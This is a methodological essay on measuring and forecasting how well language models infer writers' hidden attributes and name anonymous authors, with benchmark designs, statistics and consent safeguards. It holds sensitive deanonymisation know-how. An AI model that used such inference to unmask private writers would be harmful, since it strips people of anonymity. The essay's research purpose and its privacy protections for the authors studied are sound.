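It counts an answer as present in the internal state only if the probe gives the opposite answer when a minimal change to the question reverses the facts, and if random directions do no better than chance. A test of hidden attributes could apply the same rule to pairs of texts that differ only in a clue to the writer's region. Without such a check, the gap could overstate how much the model has inferred, because the probe learns from labelled examples that the model did not have. Outside researchers also cannot run this test on Fable 5.2 or other models whose weights are private.

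## Smooth growth and sudden jumps

*Smooth growth* means that each new model scores about as well as the trend in earlier models would predict. A *jump* is a rise between successive models that is larger than the earlier trend and measurement error allow. To tell them apart, a researcher needs the scores of several earlier models on the same test. The researcher fits a line to those scores, uses it to predict the next model's score, and works out the range that should contain the actual score 95% of the time if the trend continues. For a straight line, the range is

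predicted score ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

Here n is the number of earlier models, x is the new model's release date, x̄ is the average of the earlier models' dates xᵢ, and s is the typical distance of the earlier scores from the line. (Size or general ability could replace release date.) The multiplier t is 4.3 with four earlier models and 2.3 with ten, so a short series gives a very wide range. A score above the range counts as a jump. With only two earlier models, the line passes exactly through both scores, so s can't be estimated and no score can count as a jump.

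How smooth the growth looks also depends on the scale. A rising straight line in percentages eventually passes 100%, so researchers often use the *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of right answers. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and have no upper limit. Rises from 50% to 73% and from 88% to 95% are each about one unit on this scale.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. On a plot of score against model size, the line stays near chance and then climbs steeply. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed almost completely at simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters before its scores rose.

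Their best evidence that such changes can be hard to foresee comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But PaLM, a later Google model of the same general design, did better than chance when scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

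Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their argument: the probability of a correct answer can rise steadily while a pass-or-fail score stays flat and then shoots up. Reddit usernames make a good example. Suppose that a username is five tokens long, that a model gets each token right with probability *p*, and that the test accepts only the exact name. If the tokens were independent,

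P(exact name) = p⁵

As *p* rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, the share of exact names increases from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and then 59%. The first step adds 5 points and the last adds 26. Real usernames would show a weaker effect, because the first token or two often reveal the rest.

Wei and colleagues had already accepted part of this. On six tasks, they found that even while small models' accuracy stayed near chance, the probability they gave the right answer rose with model size. They argued that scoring could not fully explain the jumps, because steep rises also appeared on multiple-choice tests and because nobody could use the steady improvement to predict when accuracy would rise sharply.

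Later critics objected to the smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that the probability of the right option is a poor measure for multiple-choice questions, because it does not show whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. The Brier score, on which 2 is the worst result, has a similar weakness. The paper compares two models that ignore the question. With four equally common answers, a model that is always certain of the same option scores 1.5 and one that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, so the score halves although neither model knows anything. The paper also finds that some abilities appear only once a model's prediction error in training falls below a certain level, and that this threshold remains under continuous measures.

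*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, disputes Schaeffer and colleagues' reading of their own plots. It cites tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation, where it still finds breaks after the change of measure. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) describes a third position, that supposedly emergent abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and learning from examples in the prompt. This resembles the exposure argument about naming authors, that a new model looks more perceptive because it has memorized more.

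By late 2026, the evidence suggested that the choice of measure explained some reported jumps but not all. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reaches this conclusion because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures and in models' internal states. Many of these transitions occurred within a single training run. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, for example, several continuous measures of a small network's output changed abruptly at the same time.

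Changes within a single training run are much easier to interpret than differences between two commercial releases. Between releases, a developer may change the model's size, training data, later training and default reasoning effort, and any of these could raise a score suddenly. A jump between generations could therefore come from adding a large collection of forum posts to the training data, for example, so it would not show that anything emerged in Wei and colleagues' sense.

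Tests of hidden attributes are especially prone to the scoring problem because most of them use pass marks. A name is right or wrong. Staab and colleagues accepted an exact age only within five years, so a model whose typical error shrank from six years to four would go from failing to passing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form:

share of successes = P(hidden score > pass mark)

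It recommends using a continuous score where possible, looking at easy and hard cases separately, varying the prompts, and looking for internal changes that come before the visible jump.

### When a single author becomes recognisable

A pass mark can also make progress look sudden for one author and slow for everyone else. Suppose that five successive models get steadily better at naming authors, and that with each model the log-odds of naming any given author rise by 2. Suppose also that there are nine authors, each 2 units harder to name than the one before, perhaps because each has published less. This table follows the middle author and the average of all nine:

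| Model | Log-odds for the middle author | Chance of naming the middle author | Average over all nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −4 | 2% | 28% |
| Second | −2 | 12% | 39% |
| Third | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Fourth | 2 | 88% | 61% |
| Fifth | 4 | 98% | 72% |

Within two releases, the middle author goes from fairly unlikely to be named to almost certain to be named. The average across all nine authors rises by only 11 points with each release, because at any time most of them are either already easy to name or still very hard. Someone who tested the same models on only the middle author would report a breakthrough instead of steady progress.

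In Kelsey Piper's test, Claude Opus 4.6 attributed Piper's film review to someone else, and Opus 4.7 got it right. Steady improvement could also produce this result. Almost every release would correctly identify some writer whom the previous model had missed, and that writer would be the one most likely to publish an article about it.

The samples are also too small to show how much changed. If both versions had a 50% chance of naming Piper, a wrong answer followed by a right one would happen a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, Opus 4.7's five right answers out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%, and Opus 4.6's single wrong answer is compatible with a rate as high as 95%. These ranges overlap so much that the test cannot show that Opus 4.7 was better, let alone that it improved by more than the earlier trend.

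The change can still matter a great deal to the person concerned. Piper could no longer rely on anonymity, whether or not Claude's general ability had improved suddenly.

### Seventy-two models on a related task

The longest series of results on anything close to these abilities is about a different question, whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave the same 860 documents and the same prompt to 72 models from 13 labs, the oldest from July 2024 and the newest from November 2026. Each model had to judge whether the prose came from a person or an AI, and likewise for the ideas. There are four possible combinations, since either can write up the other's ideas. The main score gives each combination equal weight, so a model that always answered "human" to both questions would get 50% on prose, 50% on ideas and 25% on both together.

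| Model | Released | Prose right | Ideas right | Both right | Prose × ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 55% | 54% | 27% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 75% | 80% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 94% | 97% | 91% | 91% |

The combined score more than tripled, although neither of its parts doubled. As the last column shows, the chance of getting both answers right is roughly the product of the two separate chances, so moderate gains on each question produce a large gain on the pair. Reporting only the combined score would make the change look much more dramatic than reporting the parts.

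GPT-4o scored barely above guessing on all three measures, and GPT-5.2 falls about halfway between GPT-4o and Fable 5.2. That middle result makes it less convincing that the ability appeared suddenly, as someone who saw only GPT-4o and Fable 5.2 might conclude.

Desai and colleagues also compared the combined score with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a *capability index* that merges many benchmarks into one score for general ability. The correlation was 0.94 among the 61 models with an index score. This is good evidence that generally stronger models do better at the task, but weaker evidence of smooth growth, because a correlation can be high even when there is a jump. If the weaker half of an evenly spaced set of models scored zero and the stronger half scored 100%, the correlation between score and rank would still be about 0.87.

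A better check is to apply the definition of a jump to one company's models. OpenAI's are the most suitable, because the researchers ran all of these at the "medium" setting for reasoning effort. This table fits a straight line to four of them and predicts the fifth, first with the four combinations weighted equally and then with every document weighted equally:

| Model | Released | Both right, combinations weighted equally | Both right, documents weighted equally |
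|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 58.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 67.2% | 77.9% |
| 95% range for the next model | September 2026 | 56.5–85.4% | 68.7–95.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 85.9% | 87.1% |

GPT-6 Astra's improvement narrowly counts as a jump by the first measure but is well within the expected range by the second, even though both columns use the same models, documents and answers.

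The disagreement comes from 50 short stories that people wrote in their own words from an AI's ideas. They make up 6% of the sample but a quarter of the first score, so each story is worth half a percentage point. If GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were both nearly perfect on fully human texts, as other strong models were, the published averages imply that Sol got about 10 of the 50 right and Astra about 39. That accounts for about three-quarters of the 18.7-point rise. Fable 5.2 beats Claude Opus 5.5 by 10.3 points, of which 8.5 come from getting 17 more of these stories right.

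A change from 10 to 39 out of 50 is far too large to be chance, so OpenAI's models did change in how they judge these stories. But the sharp jump may reflect only a small shift in their estimates. Each model estimated AI's share of the ideas, from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as "AI". If GPT-5.6 Sol typically estimated 0.4 for these stories and GPT-6 Astra 0.6, that cutoff would turn a small difference into a large jump in the count. The models' estimates for each story would show whether this happened.

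The rise stopped with OpenAI's next models. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 83.7% on the first measure, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 82.7%. The labels may be part of the reason, because the benchmark counts a text as AI prose even if an AI only lightly edited it. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Nobody could reliably detect edits that small, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%.

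It is also hard to decide which of Anthropic's models succeeds which. Fable models cost several times as much to run as Opus models, so they are better treated as a separate line. Within the Opus line, scores went from 58.8% for Opus 4.6 to 62.4%, then 59.7% (Opus 4.8, May 2026), 69.1% (Opus 5, July) and 81.1% (Opus 5.5). The rise is uneven, with one small dip, and the last two steps are the largest. If Fable 5 is included, which came out 12 days after Opus 4.8 and scored 74.9%, scores jump and then fall with Opus 5. The researchers ran Opus 5.5 at medium effort and the earlier Opus models at high effort, so the setting cannot explain why Opus 5.5 did better.

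### Why this series does not measure author naming

To recognise AI writing, a model has to know the habits of a few dozen language models, whereas naming an author requires knowing about that particular person. The two abilities can also improve for different reasons. Newer models train on a web that contains far more AI-written text. Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI produced 31% of the text in a filtered sample of the web from August 2026. A model that has read more of this text will probably recognise it better, but it will not learn anything about an individual Reddit user from it.

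The models' results on the two tasks often diverge:

| Model | Human or AI, both right | Naming ICML reviewers | Naming Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91% | 55% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 84% | 22% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 81% | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 82% | not tested | 12% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 38% | 10% |

GPT-6.1 Sol was slightly better than Opus 5.5 at recognising AI writing but named less than a third as many Reddit users. Google's progress on the two tasks was also uneven. Gemini 4 Carbon came out four weeks after Gemini 4 Argon, and the researchers ran both at medium effort. Carbon beat Argon by 9 points at recognising AI writing. At naming authors, it was 2 points better on Reddit comments, 1 point better on stories, almost no better on papers and very slightly worse on the volunteers' reviews.

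The 72-model series therefore shows that one kind of inference from text has improved greatly in two years, mostly in line with general ability. There is no such series for author naming, and these results cannot show how that ability has changed.

### Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 on Reddit

In the best-known comparison of author naming, Opus 5.5 named the writer of 16.8% of the Reddit comments and Fable 5.2 named the writer of 31.1%. The 14.3-point gap is too large to be noise. Five runs of Fable 5.2 differed by at most 1.2 points, and there are enough comments that sampling error adds only a few points more.

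The researchers ran each model at its default reasoning effort, which was medium for Opus 5.5 and high for Fable 5.2. Their separate test of reasoning effort, on 442 comments, allows a comparison at the same setting. These are the results for accounts with which each model reported at least some familiarity:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 51.9% | 67.5% | 15.6 |
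| Medium | 55.5% | 68.9% | 13.4 |
| High | 56.0% | 69.8% | 13.8 |
| Maximum | 68.7% | 80.2% | 11.5 |

Fable 5.2 at high effort again leads Opus 5.5 at medium effort by 14.3 points, as in the main test. When both models use the same effort, the lead is 11 to 16 points, so extra reasoning explains little of it. Fable 5.2 at low effort almost matches Opus 5.5 at maximum effort.

The comparison is still imperfect because each model's accounts were grouped by its own familiarity ratings, so the two groups may contain different accounts. In the narrower group that each model rated "a little familiar", Opus 5.5 led at medium effort by 12.9% to 6.7%, probably because the two groups contained different people. These runs also used the coding application, where Fable 5.2 often refuses to answer. A fair test would compare the two models on one fixed list of accounts and count refusals separately.

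The gain was larger for more active users. It was 6 points among people with 1 to 50 posts and comments in the past year and 33 points among those with more than 500. In log-odds, the gains were 0.7 and 1.4, so the larger gain was twice the smaller one, compared with more than five times when measured in points. Much of the difference in points arises because active users were already close to the steep part of the curve, where the same gain in log-odds adds more points.

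Two models are too few to establish a trend, though Desai and colleagues describe this gap as evidence of rapid improvement because Anthropic released the models only seven weeks apart. If scores kept rising in a straight line, Claude would name every commenter by the end of June 2027, which is implausible because some commenters have never posted anything else. The release dates are also misleading because Fable 5.2 belongs to a more expensive line than Opus 5.5. Its direct predecessor, Fable 5.1, came out three weeks before Opus 5.5 and was not part of the author-naming test. The latest step would be small if Fable 5.1 had scored 28%, and very large if it had scored 12%. Even in the second case, it would take scores from several earlier Fable models to show whether the step was a jump.

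### Attributes on fixed datasets

For other attributes, most comparisons of successive models cover only two models, and the improvement varies widely. GPT-4 made about two-thirds fewer errors than GPT-3.5 when identifying the native language of exam essay writers, but it was not significantly better at judging Facebook users' personalities. There is no reason to expect ability to follow the same growth curve for every hidden attribute.

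The published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on SynthPAI, the set of invented Reddit users, follow different marking rules, so we can't tell how much better GPT-4o is unless both sets of answers are marked in the same way. SynthPAI should otherwise be ideal for comparing model generations because the data are public and never change.

Staab and colleagues also released a fixed set of 525 invented examples in which a person answers one question from a chatbot. GPT-4 correctly inferred the hidden attribute in 73.7% of them, and its accuracy ranged from 94.7% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 64.7% at the hardest. The hardest level leaves the most room to measure later models' progress, but the examples have been public since 2023, so newer models may have seen them in training.

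The same researchers' main test lets us compare models by size instead of generation. On the real Reddit profiles, Llama 2 was right 51% of the time with 7 billion parameters and 66% of the time with 70 billion. These two models are unusually comparable because they come from the same family, answered the same prompt, and never refused. The smaller models often ignored the required answer format, but the researchers used GPT-4 to tidy up the replies and checked any remaining problems by hand, so formatting mistakes should not account for much of the gap.

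The tenfold increase in size raised accuracy by 0.62 in log-odds. GPT-4 scored 85.5%, which is 1.11 higher in log-odds than the larger Llama model. If only size mattered, and each tenfold increase added the same amount, a Llama model would need about 4 trillion parameters to match GPT-4. Staab and colleagues say that the trend with size also holds across model families, but they had to rely on common estimates of the commercial models' sizes. GPT-4 also differed from Llama 2 in its training data and later training.

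The Llama result shows that a larger model can be much better at inferring attributes when nearly everything else stays the same. But the scores would be the same whether accuracy climbed steadily from 51% to 66% between the two sizes or rose suddenly at, say, 40 billion parameters.

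## What measurements would support a forecast

Suppose someone wants to forecast what share of little-known writers the best public model will name from 500 words in December 2027. The closest existing figures come from Reddit comments by people with 1 to 50 posts and comments in the past year. Claude Fable 5.2 named the writer of 13% of these comments, and Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 7%. These figures are a poor basis for a forecast because they cover only two models and the comments vary in length.

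Each part of the question requires a decision about measurement. "Little-known" needs a measure of exposure that doesn't depend on the model being tested. "From 500 words" means cutting every text to that length. "Name" needs a rule for near misses, such as a shortened first name. "The best public model" doesn't specify how much reasoning effort and money the tester may spend. Changing the test changes what the forecast means. Costa (2026) argues in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that a dated forecast is "a claim about a versioned measurement system" as well as a fitted curve.

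### The TruesightBench proposal

*Truesight* sets out a plan for a benchmark called TruesightBench, with four parts:

- **Attribute inference.** The model chooses from fixed options for the writer's native language, broad region, age group, education and profession, and perhaps the device they wrote on.
- **Closed-set attribution.** The model picks the author from a list, and testers vary the length of both the list and the text.
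- **Altered texts.** The model repeats both tasks after testers have shuffled the sentences, masked names of people and places, standardised punctuation and capitals, or paraphrased the text.
- **Private and public authors.** Recruits with no public writing and published writers form separate groups.

The altered texts show which clues a model relies on. If masking names cuts its accuracy on region from 70% to 40%, names accounted for much of its success. But few alterations remove only one kind of clue. A paraphrase can lose content as well as style, and shuffled sentences keep their spelling and vocabulary. The essay also suggests testing the same person's emails, essays and forum posts, which would show whether a model given someone's technical writing can identify their travel writing as theirs.

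TruesightBench has no data or results. Its author had not started the work, did not expect to for at least a year, and invited others to help build it.

The plan leaves out search tools, photographs, naming an author without a list of candidates, and models' willingness to reveal what they infer in ordinary conversation. Its author considers these important but thinks including them would make a single score hard to interpret. That is reasonable, but TruesightBench could not then answer the question about little-known writers, because that question is about naming an author without a list. The plan also doesn't explain how to keep scores comparable over several years.

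*AuthBench* has two features worth copying: it caps the number of documents per author, so that prolific writers don't dominate, and it removes duplicates and near-duplicates. But its data is public, so later models may train on it. Its tasks also involve matching texts by the same author, without asking for the author's name.

### Designing a series

A series of measurements needs to use the same unsigned texts for every model, so that differences in score come from the models and how testers run them. The texts must stay secret, because a published test may end up in later training data. Even a secret set can become easier over time, because its writers keep publishing. Someone little-known in 2026 may have a large following by 2029, and a later model could then name them without being any better at using clues. Testers should therefore re-count each writer's public writing for every new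 model, up to the date its training data ends.

Each round also needs fresh texts, to detect whether the fixed set has leaked into training data. If a new model beats an old one by 12 points on the fixed set but by only 5 on texts written last month, leaked texts may explain the 7-point difference. The fresh texts should come from the same authors where possible. Otherwise, some may be by people who became active after the old model's training data ended, which would put that model at a disadvantage.

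Companies withdraw old models, so testers should run each one on any new version of the test while they still can. Costa shows why having results on both versions matters, using data from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task models can complete half the time. Across seven models tested on two versions of METR's test, a doubling of this task length on the old version corresponded to a 2.3-fold rise on the new one. If someone joined the two series without a correction, progress would appear to speed up when the test changed.

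Testers could also build a history quickly by running old models now. The 72-model test of human and AI writing included models dating back to July 2024, so many older models were evidently still available in late 2026. That test cost $27 per 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, so a naming test on 1,560 texts would cost about $42 for a model like Sol, though more for others. The writers to be named would need to have published steadily since before 2024, so that their work could have been in the oldest models' training data.

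Testers should test every model in two ways. The first uses one prompt, one route of access and one level of reasoning effort. The second aims for the model's best performance, using the highest effort and the best of, say, five prompts, chosen on separate texts. Testers should try the same number of prompts on every model, or later models will look better simply because testers tried harder. "Medium" effort may also mean different things at different companies, so testers should record how many reasoning tokens each model uses.

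Refusals should be recorded separately. Through the API, Fable 5.2 named nobody for 6.9% of documents, but Desai and colleagues counted fewer than 2% as refusals. In most of the other cases where it named nobody, the model gave an explanation and concluded that the author was anonymous. The researchers told Anthropic and OpenAI about their findings before publishing, and they suggest that developers make models refuse such requests more often. That could lower scores without any loss of ability.

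The authors should fall into at least four groups, from people with no public writing to very prolific ones. Models' familiarity ratings predict success well, but each model may rate by a different standard, so outside counts of posts or publications are a better way to divide the groups. The group with no public writing also serves as a check, because a model that names these authors must have had some other source of information. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be an error. The earlier method it adapts also tested cases with a known effect. A naming test could use famous novelists for this purpose. If a new model fails on them, the prompt or the scoring has probably broken.

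Testers should cut each long text to several lengths, such as 125, 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 words. Comparing short texts by some people with long texts by others would mix the effect of length with the effect of the writers' fame.

### Continuous scores

Top-1 accuracy can stay at zero while a model improves. *Log loss*, the measure of error used in training, avoids this problem. It equals log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability that the model gives to the true author.

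Suppose three successive models are given the same text and assign its true author probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, each ranking some other name higher. Top-1 accuracy is zero for all three, but log loss falls from 10 bits to 6.6 and then 3.3. If a fourth model assigns 60%, accuracy on that text rises to 100%, while log loss falls by only 2.6 bits more.

If testers cannot see a commercial model's probabilities but have a list of candidates, they can ask the model to assign a probability to each. Without a list, they can run the prompt many times and count how often the right name appears, but this misses small probabilities. A model with a 1% chance of giving the right name has an 82% chance of never giving it in 20 runs. Log loss is infinite when the estimated probability of the right name is zero, so testers must choose a minimum probability in advance.

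Another useful score is the number of words a model needs to name half the authors. It resembles METR's measure of task length. Testers fit a line to accuracy at several lengths and find where it crosses 50%:

log-odds of a correct name = a + b × log₂(words)

words needed for 50% = 2^(−a/b)

For example, a model that scores 27% at 250 words and 38% at 500 would reach 50% at about 1,000. If a newer model's log-odds are 0.5 higher at every length, it would reach 50% at about 500 words.

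For little-known writers, there may be no text length at which a model reaches 50% accuracy, since Fable 5.2 fell short of 50% even on stories of more than 4,000 words by a mix of authors. For the least-known groups, testers could instead report the number of words needed for 10% accuracy. They should still report top-1 accuracy beside these scores, because that is what most people mean when they say a model named a writer.

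### Consent and privacy of the authors

Recruits would have to consent to tests by models that do not exist yet and that may identify them far more easily than current ones. They should know which companies will receive their texts and be able to withdraw. If someone withdraws, the researchers can delete that person's texts and recalculate every earlier score without them, provided they have kept a record of which texts each model got right.

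Desai and colleagues' work on conference reviews is a good example of how to handle the data. Only Hal Daumé III had access to the reviews. The companies received the text of each review but not the reviewers' names or email addresses, or the key linking them to the reviews, and the researchers did the scoring locally. For DeepSeek, they used only hosts that retain no data. For the other models, they used paid services whose terms forbid training on the inputs. They published no individual predictions.

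Keeping predictions private also protects people who never agreed to take part in the study when a model wrongly names them as the author of a text.

Sorting authors by exposure creates a further risk, because researchers have to know which pseudonyms each recruit uses. Recruits could instead count their own posts, and researchers could keep only the group each person belongs to, but the counts would then be harder to check. People who agree to all this may also differ from people who want to remain anonymous. Researchers could therefore add public posts by people who have not volunteered, reporting only totals, to see whether the results are similar.

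### How many texts and authors

The usual formula for comparing two models' scores, p₁ and p₂, on separate sets of independent texts is

texts per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, so it detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, automates this kind of calculation.

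| Scores to tell apart | Independent texts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 |

These numbers apply to each exposure group separately, so four groups would need several thousand texts.

Testing both models on the same texts reduces the number of texts needed, because texts that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise to the comparison. If only the newer model is right on 10% of the texts and only the older one is right on 5%, about 470 texts are enough to detect the 5-point gain.

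Several texts by one author count for less than the same number by different authors. If a model recognises someone once, it will probably do so again. With an average of *m* texts per author and a correlation of ρ between results for the same author, the effective number is roughly

effective number of texts = number of texts / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The 15,136 conference reviews come from 3,342 reviewers, an average of 4.5 each. If ρ, the correlation between results on texts by the same person, is 0.5, they count as about 5,500 independent texts, which is still plenty. But the 398 reviews by six volunteers count as only about 12, so Fable 5.2's score of 56% on them has a 95% range of about 28 points either way. The 0.5 is an assumption, but results do cluster by author. Opus 5.5 correctly named the reviewer for 66% of the ordinary reviews by the two most senior volunteers and 23% of those by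 the other four.

Recruiting more people is therefore better than collecting more texts from each. To match 1,560 independent texts at ρ = 0.5, researchers could use one text each from 1,560 people or four each from 975 people (3,900 texts).

Ignoring this clustering makes results look too precise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If a standard error is half its proper size, a supposed 95% range contains the true score only about two-thirds of the time. The paper tests several rewordings of each question and estimates error by resampling whole questions instead of single rewordings. A naming test can resample whole authors the same way.

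Testing on more texts won't make up for having too few models. With 1,560 independent texts, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. If models typically fall 4 points above or below their trend, the two sources of error combine to 4.2 points. Doubling the number of texts would only reduce that to 4.1 points.

### Extrapolating by date

The simplest way to forecast is to fit a straight line to the log-odds of past scores against release date and extend it by a year. This assumes that whatever has driven progress, such as more training data or better reasoning, will keep adding about as much each year.

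Extrapolating trends like this often works better than intuition. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people's forecasts for several benchmarks with the results. The median forecast was about right on two and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, probably in part because some forecasters had not extrapolated the existing trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee writes that their forecasts for software engineering, made only a month earlier, were much too conservative.

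But trends can also change. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, found that a straight line fitted in September 2024 to models' general ability would have slightly underestimated the next year's progress, probably because companies then began releasing models that reason at length before answering. The researchers deliberately chose the worst starting date for this test.

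Scores near 0% provide little information for fitting a line to log-odds. If a model names none of 300 independent authors, its true success rate could be anything up to about 1%, and the log-odds of zero are undefined. Several such scores in a row fit steady growth and no growth equally well. The line also keeps rising towards 100%, even if the highest achievable score is lower because, for example, a fifth of the texts contain too little evidence to identify who wrote them. Noisy labels lower this limit further for attributes such as personality. A forecaster has to estimate the limit separately or include it in the curve.

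### Regressing on a capability index

Ho and colleagues place models and benchmarks on a single scale. In their equation, C is a model's ability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with ability, and σ is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a share between 0 and 1:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

They fitted it to 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks. To use it for author naming, a researcher would treat the naming test as another benchmark, estimate α and D from the scores of models already tested, and predict a future model's score from a forecast of its ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same approach, and Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark showing the expected score at each level of the index.

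The forecast depends heavily on the steepness. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). This table starts from Fable 5.2's 13% on less active Reddit users and assumes this pace still holds. The values of α are made up, because nobody has measured the right one.

| Steepness (α) | Predicted score a year later |
|---|---|
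| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 4 | 57% |

With α fixed at 2, uncertainty about the pace of progress only moves the prediction between 27% and 36%. Measuring how naming scores rise with ability would therefore improve this forecast more than a better estimate of general progress would.

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, though Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it can't do so fully. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A single number may describe the ability to name authors even less well, since GPT-6.1 Sol beats Opus 5.5 at recognising AI writing but names far fewer people. A separate starting level for each company would help, but estimating it would require data from more models.

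The index also reflects models at their best, because Epoch takes each model's highest score on a benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort (*Frontier Lag*, 2026). It therefore matches a best-effort naming score better than a medium-effort one.

If most of the tested models score near zero, the curve can make a task look harder than it is. Ho and colleagues suspect this has happened with the newest benchmarks in their data. A forecast based only on such models may predict slow progress just before scores start to climb. When models score near the maximum, large gains in ability hardly change their scores, so the method can't distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one.

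### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, replace the single index with a few abilities. They collected standard benchmark results for 77 base models from 21 families and looked for combinations of scores that vary together. Three combinations captured about 97% of the variation, and the first, roughly general ability, captured nearly 80%. The other two mainly reflected reasoning and programming. The researchers then predicted a new task from a weighted sum of the three:

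log-odds of success = weight₁ × ability₁ + weight₂ × ability₂ + weight₃ × ability₃ + constant

Within a model family, each ability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Families differ in how much ability they gain from the same computing power, but the method assumes that models with the same abilities will do equally well on the new task, whoever made them.

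To test this, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equation to 47 models trained with no more computing power than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 larger ones. The predictions were accurate on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. They also published their equations in May 2024 and checked them four months later against 20 models released since then, including Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions remained accurate.

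None of the original benchmarks measures how much a model knows about obscure people, so the method might miss what matters most for author naming. A test of facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages could measure some of this knowledge. The method also needs some weaker models to score above zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model with open weights in the main naming test, named 5% of Reddit commenters, and smaller open models would probably name fewer. Scores near 100% are also a problem. On the arithmetic tasks, so many of the weaker models were almost perfect that the researchers had to fit the equation to still weaker ones to make the test meaningful.

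### Modelling each text's difficulty

An average score treats every text alike, although some authors are much easier to name than others. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, gives each question its own difficulty. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, apply it to language models:

P(model gets the text right) = σ(d × (θ − z))

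Here θ is the model's ability, z is the text's difficulty, and d is how sharply the text separates stronger models from weaker ones. In their data, θ rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. The earlier example of a jump, with nine imaginary authors, used the same equation with d equal to 1.

For author naming, the main advantage is that results on easy texts can help predict results on hard ones. Truong and colleagues split each benchmark into an easier and a harder half, estimated models' ability from the easier half, and predicted their scores on the harder half with small errors. Even if a model can't yet name little-known writers, its results on better-known ones give some evidence of its ability.

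This only works if the order of texts from easiest to hardest is roughly the same for every model, which is doubtful when companies train on different data. A programmer's forum comment may be easy for a model trained on that forum and impossible for one that was not. Texts by the same person also tend to be similarly difficult, so the equation should include one term for the author and another for the text.

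Estimating a text's difficulty also requires earlier results in which some models named its author and others failed. If every model failed, the results give only a lower bound on the difficulty, and if every model succeeded, they give only an upper bound. A text provides the most information about models that have about a 50% chance of getting it right. With d equal to 1, its information is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but only 0.05 at 5%. The discussion section of *A benchmark is a sensor* describes plotting this information across levels of ability, which would show where a test needs more texts. It also helps if the texts vary in difficulty. On three of Truong and colleagues' ten benchmarks, nearly all the questions were about equally hard, and the method failed to find a trend.

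Probabilities of a correct answer are much more informative than right-or-wrong answers for estimating difficulty. In a simulation, results from two models were enough when the researchers used probabilities, but they needed at least 64 models when they used right-or-wrong answers. However, the simulated probabilities had a typical error of only one percentage point. For a text that a model gets right half the time, reaching that precision takes about 2,500 runs, while 20 runs leave a typical error of 11 points.

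### Backtesting on later models

*Backtesting* means making a forecast with only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next. A researcher could fit all four methods to models released before January 2026, predict the naming scores of those released later that year, then move the cutoff forward a few months and repeat. Holding out models at random would make the test too easy, since a method could estimate a missing score from models released before and after the one held out.

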